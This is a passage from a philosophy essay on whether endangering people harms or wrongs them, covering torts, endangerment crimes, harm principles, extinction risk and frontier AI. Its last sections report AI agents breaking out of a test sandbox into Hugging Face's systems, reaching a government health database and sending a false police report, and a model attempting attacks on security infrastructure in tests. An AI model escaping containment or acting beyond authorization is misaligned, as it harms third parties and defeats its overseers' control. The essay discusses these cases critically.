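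The guarantee is much less valuable when the threatened harm is death, because no later payment can make up for it. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss McCarthy's example of Jones, whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. She might have accepted the risk beforehand for a modest sum, so paying her that sum now may be fairer than waiting to see whether she falls ill. The guarantee also assumes that a victim can later prove who injured her. If a leak raises a town's cancer rate from 10% to 15%, it probably causes a third of the cases, but no patient can show that the leak caused hers. Handfield and Pisciotta consider making the defendant in such cases pay each patient in proportion to the share of the risk he created.

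But McCarthy's theory compensates people for a worse prospect, and a prospect can get worse without anyone's life going worse. A woman who is paid $10 for a risk of losing $100, and never loses the $100, ends up $10 better off than if nobody had endangered her. That result is fine if she had a right not to be exposed to the risk, but it is odd if the $10 was meant to repair a $10 harm.

Bnefsi (2023), in *Ways to Reform the Law*, asks courts to recognise a new tort called "infliction of precarity", for putting someone in a state of persistent and heightened vulnerability. He argues that this harms people whether or not anything happens to them, because it reduces their ability to secure their lives against danger. He compares it with assault and false imprisonment, which already protect people's dignity and freedom as well as their bodies.

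The requirement of persistence would rule out claims against most careless drivers. Someone like Buckley would meet it, because his years in the dust left him with a danger that would last for decades. But if reduced security is bad in itself, a brief loss of it would seem to be a brief harm, and Bnefsi may need the requirement more to keep the tort workable than to identify who has been harmed. The sleeper was in danger for about a second, so she would have no claim for precarity, and any legal action against the shooter would probably have to come from a prosecutor.

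## Criminal punishment for endangering without harming

Criminal courts punish many people who injure nobody, including would-be murderers who miss, drivers who take blind bends on the wrong side of the road, and drunk drivers who get home without incident. Prosecutors in these cases don't have to show that the defendant left anyone worse off. But the offences require very different amounts of danger, and some require none, so they are weak evidence that the law treats exposure to risk as a harm.

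### Attacks and endangerments

A charge of attempted murder doesn't fit the roulette player, because she wasn't trying to kill anyone. In *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), the philosopher of criminal law Antony Duff distinguishes people who attack others from people who only endanger them. An attacker intends to do harm and does something that threatens it, and an attempt is an attack that fails. Duff calls a contract killing hostile even if the killer feels no hatred for his victim, because he directs the act against her.

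In Duff's sense, you endanger someone when you create a significant risk of harming them, meaning one that gives you a reason to stop or take precautions. People can do this without realising it. When they are to blame, it is usually for recklessness, which shows indifference to the victim rather than hostility. The difference is clearest when nobody gets hurt, because a would-be murderer has then failed, whereas a reckless driver may be relieved to have missed the pedestrian.

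The roulette player is harder to classify than the driver, because she wants to endanger the sleeper but not to kill them. Marcelo Ferrante's comment on *Criminalizing Endangerment* describes attackers, in Duff's sense, as people who intend either harm or a risk of harm, which would make her an attacker. English law has no general offence of endangering people, so if she only endangered the sleeper, a prosecutor would need a specific offence that covered what she did, perhaps a firearms offence.

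The law on attempts gives the Risk Harm Thesis little support. English and American courts can convict people of attempts that could never have succeeded. In Rowe's example, Beth fires a blank at Adam, believing that it will kill him. She could be guilty of attempted murder, but Adam was never in danger, so we can't justify punishing her on the ground that she harmed him by putting him at risk.

### Pointing an empty gun

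The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws many American states have drawn on, contains a general offence of endangerment. Section 211.2 applies to anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The words "may place" extend the offence to people who endanger nobody. According to the official commentary, someone who fires at an occupied building can be guilty even if all the occupants are out, unless he knew they were. The section also requires courts to presume recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not he thought it was loaded.

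State courts have disagreed about whether pointing an empty gun at someone counts as criminal endangerment. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania overturned the conviction of a woman who had aimed an unloaded BB gun at two police officers after arguing with them. Pennsylvania had copied the model offence but left out the presumption about guns, and the court held that she had to create real danger, not just fear of it. It contrasted her case with an earlier one in which pulling the trigger on a live cartridge that misfired was enough for a conviction.

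The Supreme Court of North Dakota reached the opposite result in *State v. Meier* (1988). Clarence Meier fired two shots near a farmhouse and then walked towards two officers, pointing his rifle at them. The rifle was empty by then. North Dakota's statute counts a "potential for harm" as a risk even if nobody's safety is in jeopardy, and the court thought it was enough that the rifle might have been loaded. Knowing that it was empty would have been a defence, but the trial judge wasn't convinced that Meier knew. A dissenting judge thought it essential to establish whether the gun was loaded. Vermont's highest court had taken the same view in 1977, but the Vermont statute, as reproduced in WomensLaw's *Recklessly endangering another person*, now presumes danger whether or not the gun was loaded.

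The roulette player would clearly be guilty in North Dakota. In Pennsylvania, her guilt could depend on which moment the court examined for danger. Unlike the BB gun, her revolver contained a live round, but it couldn't have fired on that pull of the trigger either. A court would probably convict her anyway, perhaps by treating the spin of the cylinder and the pull of the trigger as a single act. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that the usual understanding of risks as probabilities can't account for most endangerment offences, including most of those based on section 211.2.

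Cases like Meier's are a particular problem for anyone who cites these offences in support of the Risk Harm Thesis, because the officers were frightened but in no physical danger. The offender's attitude also affects how serious the crime is. In North Dakota, creating a substantial risk of death is a felony if the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life, and otherwise a misdemeanor. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* sets out a felony that requires both "depraved indifference to human life" and a "grave risk of death". The size of the danger clearly matters in New York, but in North Dakota the same danger can lead to a felony or a misdemeanor charge, which is easier to explain if the state is punishing indifference than if it is punishing a harm that the exposure did to the victim.

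### Offences that require no danger

German law distinguishes conduct that actually endangers someone from conduct that is usually dangerous. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, describe two of its driving offences. A driver who is unfit through drink commits one offence even if the roads are deserted, and a more serious one if he puts another person in danger. German theorists call the first abstract endangerment and the second concrete endangerment.

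Duff and Marshall think that "abstract endangerment" covers two different kinds of conduct. Suppose a man drives round a blind bend on the wrong side of the road and nobody is coming. He endangers no one, but he takes an unreasonable risk of doing so. Suppose instead that a woman has taken tests that show she can drive safely with slightly more alcohol in her blood than the law allows. If she does so, she neither creates nor takes an unreasonable risk, yet she is guilty of the same offence as a driver who can barely see the road. Similarly, an expert driver may break a speed limit where she knows it is safe, and she too is guilty of an offence.

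Even if exposure to risk is always a harm, that can't explain why the state may punish the woman who passed the tests or the man on the empty road, because neither exposed anyone to an unreasonable risk.

### Two readings of the harm principle

Mill's harm principle seems to forbid punishing people who harm no one, but this depends on what the principle requires. James Edwards, in *Harm Principles* (2014), distinguishes several versions. On an act-centred reading, the state may punish an act only if the act is harmful. On an instrumental reading, it may punish the act only if doing so will probably prevent harm. (There is also a reading that looks at the lawmaker's purpose, which Edwards thinks is closest to Mill's own words.)

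Edwards uses the English offence of battery to show that a law can satisfy one of the two readings but not the other. Battery includes unwanted touching that does no harm. If the state allowed harmless touching, more people would try it, and some would misjudge it or start a fight. Punishing the harmless cases may therefore prevent harmful ones, which satisfies the instrumental reading but not the act-centred one. Conversely, banning a harmful trade might leave it to less scrupulous people who make it more harmful, in which case the ban targets a harmful activity but prevents no harm.

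A ban on playing Russian roulette with a sleeping person prevents deaths whether or not the exposure to risk harms the sleeper. Whether risk is itself a harm therefore matters only if the law punishes endangerment for the act itself, rather than to prevent deaths.

Only the strictest form of the act-centred reading needs the Risk Harm Thesis. Edwards mentions one version that is satisfied if an act creates an unjustified risk of harm, and another that is satisfied if acts of that type tend to be harmful. Either version would allow a ban on roulette without implying that the sleeper was worse off. Duff and Marshall also think our reasons for punishing people who cause harm apply equally to people who directly risk causing it.

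These changes could look ad hoc without a reason to accept a harm principle in the first place. Edwards sketches two arguments for one without endorsing either. According to one argument, the state may coerce people only if their conduct would give somebody else a grievance, and only harm or a risk of harm does that. This supports an act-centred principle. But if Bowen is right that the shooter wronged the sleeper without harming her, the sleeper has a grievance anyway, as does the householder in Ripstein's case of the uninvited nap. The argument would then allow the state to ban roulette, but it would no longer show that harm is what matters.

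The other argument starts from the damage that criminal law does. Prison can traumatise people, end their careers and break up their families, and courts sometimes punish people who don't deserve it. On this argument, the state should punish people only if doing so will probably prevent other harms. This supports the instrumental reading. It is also the stronger argument for people who disagree about the sleeper, because it doesn't depend on whether the shooter harmed or wronged her.

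### Feinberg's rule

Under the instrumental reading, lawmakers still have to decide which risks are serious enough to ban. Feinberg proposed in *Harm to Others* that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify a ban. Lawmakers should also consider how valuable the dangerous conduct is, as they do when they allow ambulances to speed.

Suppose a trader stores fireworks in the cellar of a block of flats, which creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill twenty people. Children playing football in the yard outside have an even chance each year of breaking a window worth $200. The explosion is 5,000 times less likely than the broken window, but the expected loss from the cellar is 0.002 deaths a year, or $20,000 if we value preventing a death at $10 million, compared with $100 a year from the football.

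Feinberg's rule therefore supports banning the fireworks and leaving the children alone, especially since the trader could easily rent a warehouse and the window's owner can ask the parents to pay. Multiplying the harm by its probability is only one way to apply the rule, and people may reasonably give extra weight to a disaster that kills twenty people at once.

The rule can justify the ban without counting exposure as a harm. If traders kept fireworks in 10,000 such cellars, we would expect about one explosion a year, so a ban would save about twenty lives a year. Lawmakers who thought the exposure also harmed the residents would have an extra reason for the ban.

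### How remote a risk the state may punish

Feinberg's rule sets no minimum probability, so even a very unlikely harm could justify punishment if it would be bad enough. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed a crime of endangering humanity. Feinberg's reasoning also applies to conduct that leads to harm only indirectly. Critics worry that the instrumental reading would let the state punish almost anything, since almost anything could contribute to some harm.

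The legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch try to prevent this by asking whether we can fairly hold someone responsible for the harm. Duff and Marshall discuss a man who leaves a gun in his car, where a thief might steal it and shoot somebody. If he left it there to help the thief, he shares responsibility for the shooting. If he just forgot it, Simester and von Hirsch would be much more reluctant to blame him for what the thief chose to do. This limit does not follow from the instrumental reading itself, on which all that matters is whether punishing him would prevent harm. Edwards suggests treating it as part of a separate requirement that the state punish only wrongful conduct.

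Duff and Marshall accept that people may have a civic duty to think about what others could do with the guns they own. That seems right, although a similar duty about kitchen knives would be excessive. People will disagree about what reasonable care involves, so lawmakers have good reason to write precise rules about licences and locked cabinets. Those rules will also apply to careful owners who would have been safe without them.

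Douglas Husak, another theorist of criminal law, proposes limits on this sort of overreach. He thinks a criminal law should target a nontrivial harm or evil and be no broader than necessary. He also discusses a condition that most people who commit an offence must cause harm or create an unjustified risk. Suppose 40 of every 100 drivers over a certain alcohol limit are unfit to drive. The limit would fail this condition, even if it saved many more lives than a looser one. Duff and Marshall wouldn't insist on a majority. Their view seems better when the possible harm is death, since asking 60 safe drivers to take a taxi may be a small burden compared with the benefit of keeping 40 dangerous ones off the road.

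Convicting one of the safe drivers is harder to defend than asking her to take a taxi. Husak regards such convictions as unfortunate but sometimes a practical necessity. Duff and Marshall answer that she is guilty of breaking a rule, not of endangering anyone. They argue that the state can justify the rule because it prevents deaths and isn't too burdensome. Citizens owe it to each other to obey such rules, even if they would be safe without them, so her offence wrongs her fellow citizens. They add that the court shouldn't assume in sentencing her that she was unfit to drive unless the prosecution has proved it.

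Lawmakers could instead let skilled drivers earn an exemption by passing a test. But somebody would have to pay for the tests, and if the drivers paid, the rich could buy their way out of rules that bind everyone else. And a skilled driver who skipped the test would still break the rule without endangering anyone.

None of this shows that she should have a criminal record. Germany deals with many minor breaches through administrative penalties, and Duff and Marshall claim only that there is a good reason to criminalize breaking such a rule, one that other considerations might outweigh. For a driver who really was safe, a fine would probably be enough.

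### Longer sentences for actual danger

The best evidence for the Risk Harm Thesis in these laws is the difference between the two German offences. A driver who is unfit to drive because of alcohol faces up to a year in prison, but if he endangers somebody's life or limb, the maximum rises to five years. One of two equally drunk and reckless drivers could get a much longer sentence because a cyclist happened to be on the road. If he missed her and she never noticed, a defender of the thesis can say that the extra years are for the harm of exposing her to danger.

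A driver who misses a cyclist could justifiably receive a longer sentence than a driver on an empty road, because only the first wronged a particular person. This justification would hold whether or not the cyclist was worse off. Harm to her is another possible explanation for the longer sentence, but the law doesn't need it.

The more serious offence also covers danger to valuable property. A drunk driver who narrowly misses an expensive parked car can face the same five-year maximum, but hardly anyone would say that the near miss left the car's sleeping owner worse off. If the higher maximum in German law can be justified without harm to the owner, its justification may not require harm to the cyclist either.

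## Risk to humanity as a whole

A drunk driver endangers people nearby, but a large enough nuclear war could kill everyone alive. Endangering everyone at once may cause a harm that we miss if we only add up the risks to eight billion individuals.

### A million people at the same odds

Suppose a factory exposes each of a town's million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. In the first version, it leaks a chemical into the water, and the deaths are independent of one another. The chance that everyone survives is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 36.8%, so the chance of at least one death is about 63.2%. (Smith gives roughly 64% for his polluted river, which has the same numbers.) In the second version, the water is clean, but the factory has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding and killing the whole town.

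| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 36.8% | 99.9999% |
| Chance of exactly one death | 36.8% | None |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically none | 1 in a million |

The two versions cause the same amount of risk-harm if it is measured by each person's own chance of death. If the shared risk causes more, the extra harm must come from the fact that the townspeople would all die together.

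In one respect, the shared risk is better for them. A woman with a hundred close friends and relatives in the town has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing at least one of them to the chemical, but the explosion can't leave her bereaved because it would kill her too. The shared risk is worse for her if she writes poems in a language that only this town speaks. If the chemical killed her, her readers would almost certainly survive, whereas the explosion would kill every reader she could ever have, a loss that her own chance of death doesn't reflect.

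Extinction would cause losses of this kind everywhere. McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, recounts Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second would end human experience and progress in knowledge.

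If he was right, expected deaths greatly understate what is at stake. Suppose eight billion people share a one-in-eight-billion chance of extinction. The expected number of deaths is one. But if losing the future is as bad as a trillion further deaths, the expected loss is equivalent to 126 deaths. That is a powerful reason not to take the gamble, but this entire loss is outcome-harm multiplied by its probability, and none of that harm occurs if humanity survives. A shared risk does extra risk-harm only if it leaves someone or something worse off even when the catastrophe never happens.

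### People alive today

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. McKinnon describes his thought experiment, in which an asteroid is certain to destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. The asteroid wouldn't shorten your life, yet Scheffler thinks it plausible that we would lose interest in projects such as finding a cure for cancer, and even in some everyday pleasures.

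His argument includes people whom a count of threatened deaths would leave out. A ninety-year-old botanist has almost no chance of dying in a catastrophe fifty years from now, but she has a stake in whether humanity survives because the catastrophe could make the seed collection she spent her life building useless.

However, the asteroid in Scheffler's example is certain to hit, and people know about it. On his account, valuing something involves beliefs, deliberation, attitudes and dispositions, and a danger that nobody notices changes none of these. If the botanist never hears about the danger, she carries on with her collection, and if the catastrophe never happens, her successors plant the seeds. Because she has successors, her work keeps its worth even if, as a defender of risk-harm could argue, that worth depends on there being successors, whatever she believes.

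A known but uncertain danger also affects people much less than Scheffler's asteroid would. McKinnon notes that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which comes to 9.5% over a century. Economists have used that figure and have not noticeably lost interest in their work. Any distress it does cause is a harm, but it is the familiar harm of fear.

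### People who may never be born

Extinction would also prevent an enormous number of people from existing. In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons against causing it: it would keep people from being born, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to people who already exist, and cause psychological trauma. She argued that contractualists can accept only the last two. Someone who never exists can't object or receive a justification.

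Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to her and to Johann Frick, who reached a similar conclusion. They point out that she and Frick both assume merely possible people can't be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to be brought into existence. They think nothing in either moral theory rules out such a claim.

Even if they are right, it is hard to see how an unrealized risk harms future people. Consider a woman born in 1970, who might never have existed if the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had led to war. There was no war, so if she had a claim to exist, that claim was met. The danger also ended before she existed, so it could not have made her less safe. If war had prevented her from existing, she would have had no life for it to make worse, so it would have harmed her only if never existing can itself be a harm.

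The dispute does affect whether the crisis could have *wronged* her. On Bowen's account, people have rights against acts that could easily have left them much worse off. If never existing isn't worse for a person, the leaders who risked war didn't infringe any of her rights by risking her non-existence. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right that it can be worse, the leaders may have infringed such a right.

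Lasting dangers are a simpler case. If a government builds an automatic missile system that stays armed for a century, it exposes people born during that century to the same kind of risk as everyone already alive.

### Humanity and its security

Perhaps the victim is humanity itself. The philosopher Larry May, whose theory of international crimes McKinnon examines, compares humanity to a club. A club has an interest in protecting its members from harm, because such harm could damage its reputation or threaten its existence. Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman reject this reasoning. They argue that the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims, but that it doesn't follow that the Nazis harmed humanity itself.

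Some of the disagreement may be about the word "humanity". Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use it in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. If humanity is only the people now alive, harming it may just mean harming them, but if it is a species or a civilization that could outlast them, it could also suffer a loss separate from theirs.

McKinnon mentions a period when there may have been as few as 2,000 to 5,000 *Homo sapiens*, so that a disease or an environmental disaster could easily have wiped them out. Nobody imposed this danger, and presumably nobody knew that the whole species was at risk. This is humanity's nearest equivalent to Stefánsson's woman with the undetected heart condition. Humanity survived and spread across the world, and it is hard to say what it lost. It is also hard to say what a club loses if its hall nearly burns down and no member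 finds out, since the club still has its members, its hall and its plans.

Security might instead be a shared good that someone could damage by endangering everyone. Waldron (2012), in *Safety and Security*, tries to clarify what people mean by security when they talk of trading liberty for it. He includes physical safety, freedom from fear, protection for people's ordinary ways of life, and assurance. According to Waldron, people aren't secure just because they turn out to be safe, since they need to count on their safety in advance to make plans.

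This seems to imply that the people in the factory town were insecure even if the factory never exploded. But if they knew nothing about the danger, they could plan as well as Herington's Bao could.

Economists call something a public good if its supplier can't exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Waldron doubts that security usually fits this description. Poor people in Israel who had to take buses were more exposed to terrorist attacks than people who could avoid buses, and a government that shoots suspected terrorists on sight endangers anyone who resembles one. Protection against extinction fits much better, because whoever diverts an asteroid saves everybody. Clean air is also a public good, though its benefits go to the individual people who breathe it. So when a good that everyone shares is at risk, humanity as a whole may not lose anything beyond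 what individual people lose.

Some goods, such as living in a tolerant society, are communal in a stronger sense, because you can enjoy them only if others do too. The criminologist Ian Loader and the legal theorist Neil Walker think security is one of these goods. Waldron sees some truth in this but insists that security must remain based on the physical safety of individuals, calling it a "structured function of individual safety".

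A function needn't be a simple sum, so Waldron's view allows shared risks to matter in a special way. However, his main worry is that governments may protect some people by endangering others. The factory explosion would affect everybody alike, so that worry gives us no reason to think it worse than the chemical.

### Ramsey's infants and Walzer's hostages

Governments have already exposed most of the world to a shared risk through nuclear deterrence. In the 1960s, the Christian ethicist Paul Ramsey compared the threat to destroy an enemy's cities with tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. He imagined a holiday weekend when nobody dies on the roads because every driver has found a baby on his bumper and is driving with extreme care. Ramsey thought it would be wrong to regulate traffic this way, however well it worked.

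The example involves more than risk. If reckless drivers used to kill many babies, the babies tied to bumpers might be safer than before. They would still have a serious complaint, because someone had tied them there and used the danger to them to control other people's behaviour. Ramsey's analogy therefore doesn't show that exposure to risk makes their treatment wrong, let alone that exposure is a harm.

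Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that deterrence threatens people without confining them. People in a target city work, marry and bring up children much as they would have otherwise, and many rarely think about the missiles. This is a real difference, since being tied to a bumper would be terrible for a baby even if the car never moved.

But Walzer's reply answers only the complaint about captivity. The sleeper in the roulette case wasn't tied up either, and she also went on with her life the next day. Walzer didn't think his reply made deterrence innocent. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, says that Walzer approved of deterrence reluctantly, and quotes his line "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it".

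Walzer's description somewhat supports the view that exposure can wrong people without harming them. A villager might live near a missile base for thirty years without knowing it was there. Apart from what her government spent on weapons, it would be hard to find anything in her life that the danger made worse. But if the opposing government was prepared to kill her for something her leaders might do, she would have good reason to resent it.

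The danger also extended to countries that neither side was trying to deter. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a nation that knows its retaliation might put enough fallout, ash and dust into the atmosphere to destroy the human race. A farmer in a neutral country would then be at risk, but Ramsey's objection doesn't cover him because he isn't a hostage: neither side used the threat to his life to influence its enemy. He could still object, as the residents of Chandler did about self-driving cars, that other people decided what risk he would run.

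Supporters of deterrence could answer that it reduced the farmer's risk by preventing a war. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, observed that opponents of nuclear weapons tended to fear nuclear war more than they feared the Soviet Union, while the reverse tended to be true of supporters. Relative frequencies couldn't settle the disagreement, because there had been only one cold war. The U.S. Catholic bishops took an intermediate position. Their pastoral letter, quoted in Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, gave deterrence "strictly conditional acceptance" as a step towards disarmament. Their view suggests that a government may owe people a serious effort to end a shared danger even if it can't safely end it at once.

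### McKinnon's crime of postericide

McKinnon proposes that international criminal law prohibit some ways of endangering humanity. She calls the offence postericide and defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity." She uses "near extinction" to mean a state in which a process is under way that would wipe out humanity if it continued, and she calls such a process an extinction mechanism. The offence consists of starting an extinction mechanism or making an existing one worse.

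McKinnon gives two imaginary examples. In the first, a president who thinks climate change is a hoax withdraws the United States from the Paris Agreement, China follows, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. In the second, a company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, then collapses in a financial crash. The spraying stops while greenhouse gas levels are still high, and temperatures shoot up. She doesn't say that either example meets every condition for the crime. She also doesn't want to prosecute ordinary people for their everyday emissions.

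McKinnon bases the crime on human security. She avoids relying on the badness of total extinction because she doubts that international criminal law exists to protect progress in knowledge or the conditions for valuing things. But she hesitates to say that each person has a right to security against every other person. Suppose most people freely decide not to have children, and within a century only a few scattered groups still do. If there were such a right, the childless would have violated everybody's, including their own. She prefers to follow Waldron in treating security as a public good that makes other rights possible.

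McKinnon makes two claims about harm that are easy to confuse. The first is that near extinction would do terrible damage to the people living through it, and the second is that conduct creating a serious danger of near extinction already damages their security. The first claim is enough to justify a criminal law on the instrumental reading of the harm principle, and it doesn't require exposure to risk to be a harm. The second does require this if it covers dangers that go unnoticed, and McKinnon gives no separate reason to think that such dangers leave anyone worse off.

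McKinnon compares postericide with drunk driving, which is an offence even when the driver endangers nobody. But lawmakers can set an alcohol limit by studying thousands of crashes, and there are no comparable records of human extinction. McKinnon answers with the philosopher Henry Shue's principle that we may ignore precise probabilities, above a minimum likelihood, if the possible loss is massive, we understand how it would happen, the conditions for it are building up, and prevention wouldn't cost too much. This principle works fairly well for global warming but less well for the dangers McKinnon describes as poorly understood, such as those from nanotechnology or AI, so her law might give the least guidance on the risks that are hardest to assess.

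International criminal law currently has no crimes of endangerment, and McKinnon says that all its existing offences require intention. McKinnon's proposed crime would include recklessness. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime, omnicide, which covers only the intentional destruction of humanity. Few people want that outcome, and a company that knowingly risked everyone's survival for profit would probably not be guilty of omnicide.

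May's theory would exclude postericide for another reason. He thinks that an international crime must normally attack people as members of a smaller group, such as an ethnic or religious one, whereas extinction threatens them simply as human beings. McKinnon rejects this requirement, and it would be strange if an attack were less of an international concern because it threatened everyone. Altman and Wellman's view suits her better, since they require only that violations of basic rights be widespread or systematic.

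She also uses Duff's idea that criminals must answer to their political community. In one version, people who endanger humanity answer to future generations, and in another, to everyone alive now. Humphreys, in *Against future generations*, complains that appeals to future people in climate debates obscure important boundaries. His worry bears on the first version, though he isn't discussing postericide. The second version avoids both this worry and the dispute about people who may never exist.

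A court would find nuclear weapons especially difficult. A president who kept a large arsenal might seem to recklessly risk near extinction, but she could say she was preventing a war. The judges would have to decide whether deterrence made everyone safer, a question Cold War governments and their critics never agreed on. The United States, Russia and China have also not joined the International Criminal Court.

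McKinnon herself raises two practical objections. Adding postericide to international criminal law might make that law even more fragile, and rich and powerful people might go to great lengths to hide what they are doing. If a laboratory concealed a dangerous experiment to avoid prosecution, others would be less able to stop it.

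## Whether frontier AI development already wrongs everyone exposed to it

McKinnon counts AI among the poorly understood dangers to humanity, and the companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, now warn about it themselves. If their warnings are right, they are in roughly the position of the factory that might explode. They may then already be wronging everyone they endanger, even if no catastrophe ever happens. The argument for this has four premises:

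1. Frontier AI developers knowingly raise the probability of a catastrophe that could kill anyone alive.
2. The people they expose have not agreed to the risk.
3. Knowingly exposing people to a serious risk of death without their agreement wrongs them, unless something sufficiently justifies it.
4. Nothing sufficiently justifies it here.

Bowen and Kumar could accept the third premise and still insist that people who escape the catastrophe are no worse off, because the premise doesn't include the claim that exposure harms anyone.

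*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), defends a similar conclusion. Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Nobody sane would agree. Häggström thinks that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had even more reason not to take the risk of releasing the model GPT-5. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but vastly more lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people he was putting at risk.

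Häggström concludes that building ever more powerful AI is morally impermissible unless the companies can give meaningful guarantees that it won't one day kill us all. He stops short of claiming there that the companies wrong everyone, since an act can be impermissible without wronging any particular person. Juggling a poet's only manuscript beside a fire may be an example. He comes closer to that claim when he calls pressing ahead without democratic consent an apparent injustice against all of us, partly because even successful AI development would transform work and society.

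The argument needs the third premise to show that each exposed person has a complaint. Philosophers have developed their accounts of pure risk mostly through examples involving guns, cars and careless doctors, so we partly have to infer what those accounts imply about AI. The fourth premise would fail if people had agreed to the risk collectively, through well-informed democratic decisions. Collective agreement would be enough because giving each person a veto would block almost every large project. The premise would also fail if the benefits were great enough, reached the people who bear the risk, and weren't available more safely.

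### What the developers know

It is easier to show that the developers know about the danger than that they increase it. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) collects warnings from the companies' executives and researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper mentioned harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

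Some of these statements are weaker evidence than they look. The complaint also quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but Tamlyn Hunt, who sued OpenAI himself in 2025, concedes in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking. Amodei's 25% isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction, since the future could go very badly and still leave most people alive.

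When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in 2026, it said in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Companies have good legal reasons to tell investors about anything that might go wrong, so the filing shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to disclose it, but not how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

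OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is more specific, but it concerns cyberattacks rather than extinction. OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcement is evidence that OpenAI knows it is building something dangerous, but the company also said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

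Some people who worry about AI don't think talk of extinction helps. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who call AI a saviour and people who call it an existential threat both avoid the real questions of responsibility. They say they take long-term risks seriously, so they are criticising the debate more than denying the danger. Amodei also criticises "doomerism", some of which he finds close to religion or science fiction. But according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that we were "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

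Whether any developer raises the risk depends on what would have happened otherwise. Häggström describes how OpenAI began partly from distrust of DeepMind, and how Anthropic and xAI began from distrust of OpenAI. Each could say that it makes everyone safer by building advanced AI before someone less careful does. They can't all be the most careful, though, and every new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that AI might also save us from other disasters. If it prevented enough of them, developers would be lowering the total risk, much as supporters of nuclear deterrence claimed to be doing.

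So the first premise is plausible, but nobody has established it the way crash statistics establish the danger of drunk driving. The rest of the argument is still worth examining on the assumption that the premise is true.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their supposedly protected environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The nonprofits allege in their complaint that OpenAI took days to notice, and that agents from various companies gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

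These harms or intrusions have already happened, so their victims can complain without relying on a theory of pure risk. Hugging Face can complain about the break-in itself. A person whose data and electricity supply were unaffected can't make that complaint, just as a pedestrian can't complain of being hit when a driver hit someone else.

The break-in still matters as evidence, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites it as a sign of growing risk. OpenAI later ran tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. An unauthorized attack by GPT‑5.6 Sol under those conditions was a normal result in Smith's sense, since it would have needed no special explanation.

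Getting from there to extinction takes several more steps. Häggström argues that a machine could become far better than people at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, that developers could build one fairly soon, and that its goals may be very different from ours unless developers find a way to prevent this. The break-in is mostly relevant to the last claim, because the agents did something that OpenAI hadn't authorized. It is much less relevant to whether any system could defeat all of humanity.

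### A farmer who cannot get out of the way

Imagine a farmer in the Bolivian highlands who has never used a chatbot or heard of OpenAI. Suppose that frontier AI gives him an illustrative 10% chance of dying over the next ten years, that he can do nothing to change this, and that in the end nothing happens.

Finkelstein would say that the risk frustrates an exposed man's preference for safety, which he presumably has even if he has never thought about AI. But he wants to be safe so that he can go on living and look after his family, and if no catastrophe occurs, he will have done both. He might also object to strangers gambling with his children's lives for profit, whatever the outcome, but he would then be objecting to how they treat him rather than to a harm.

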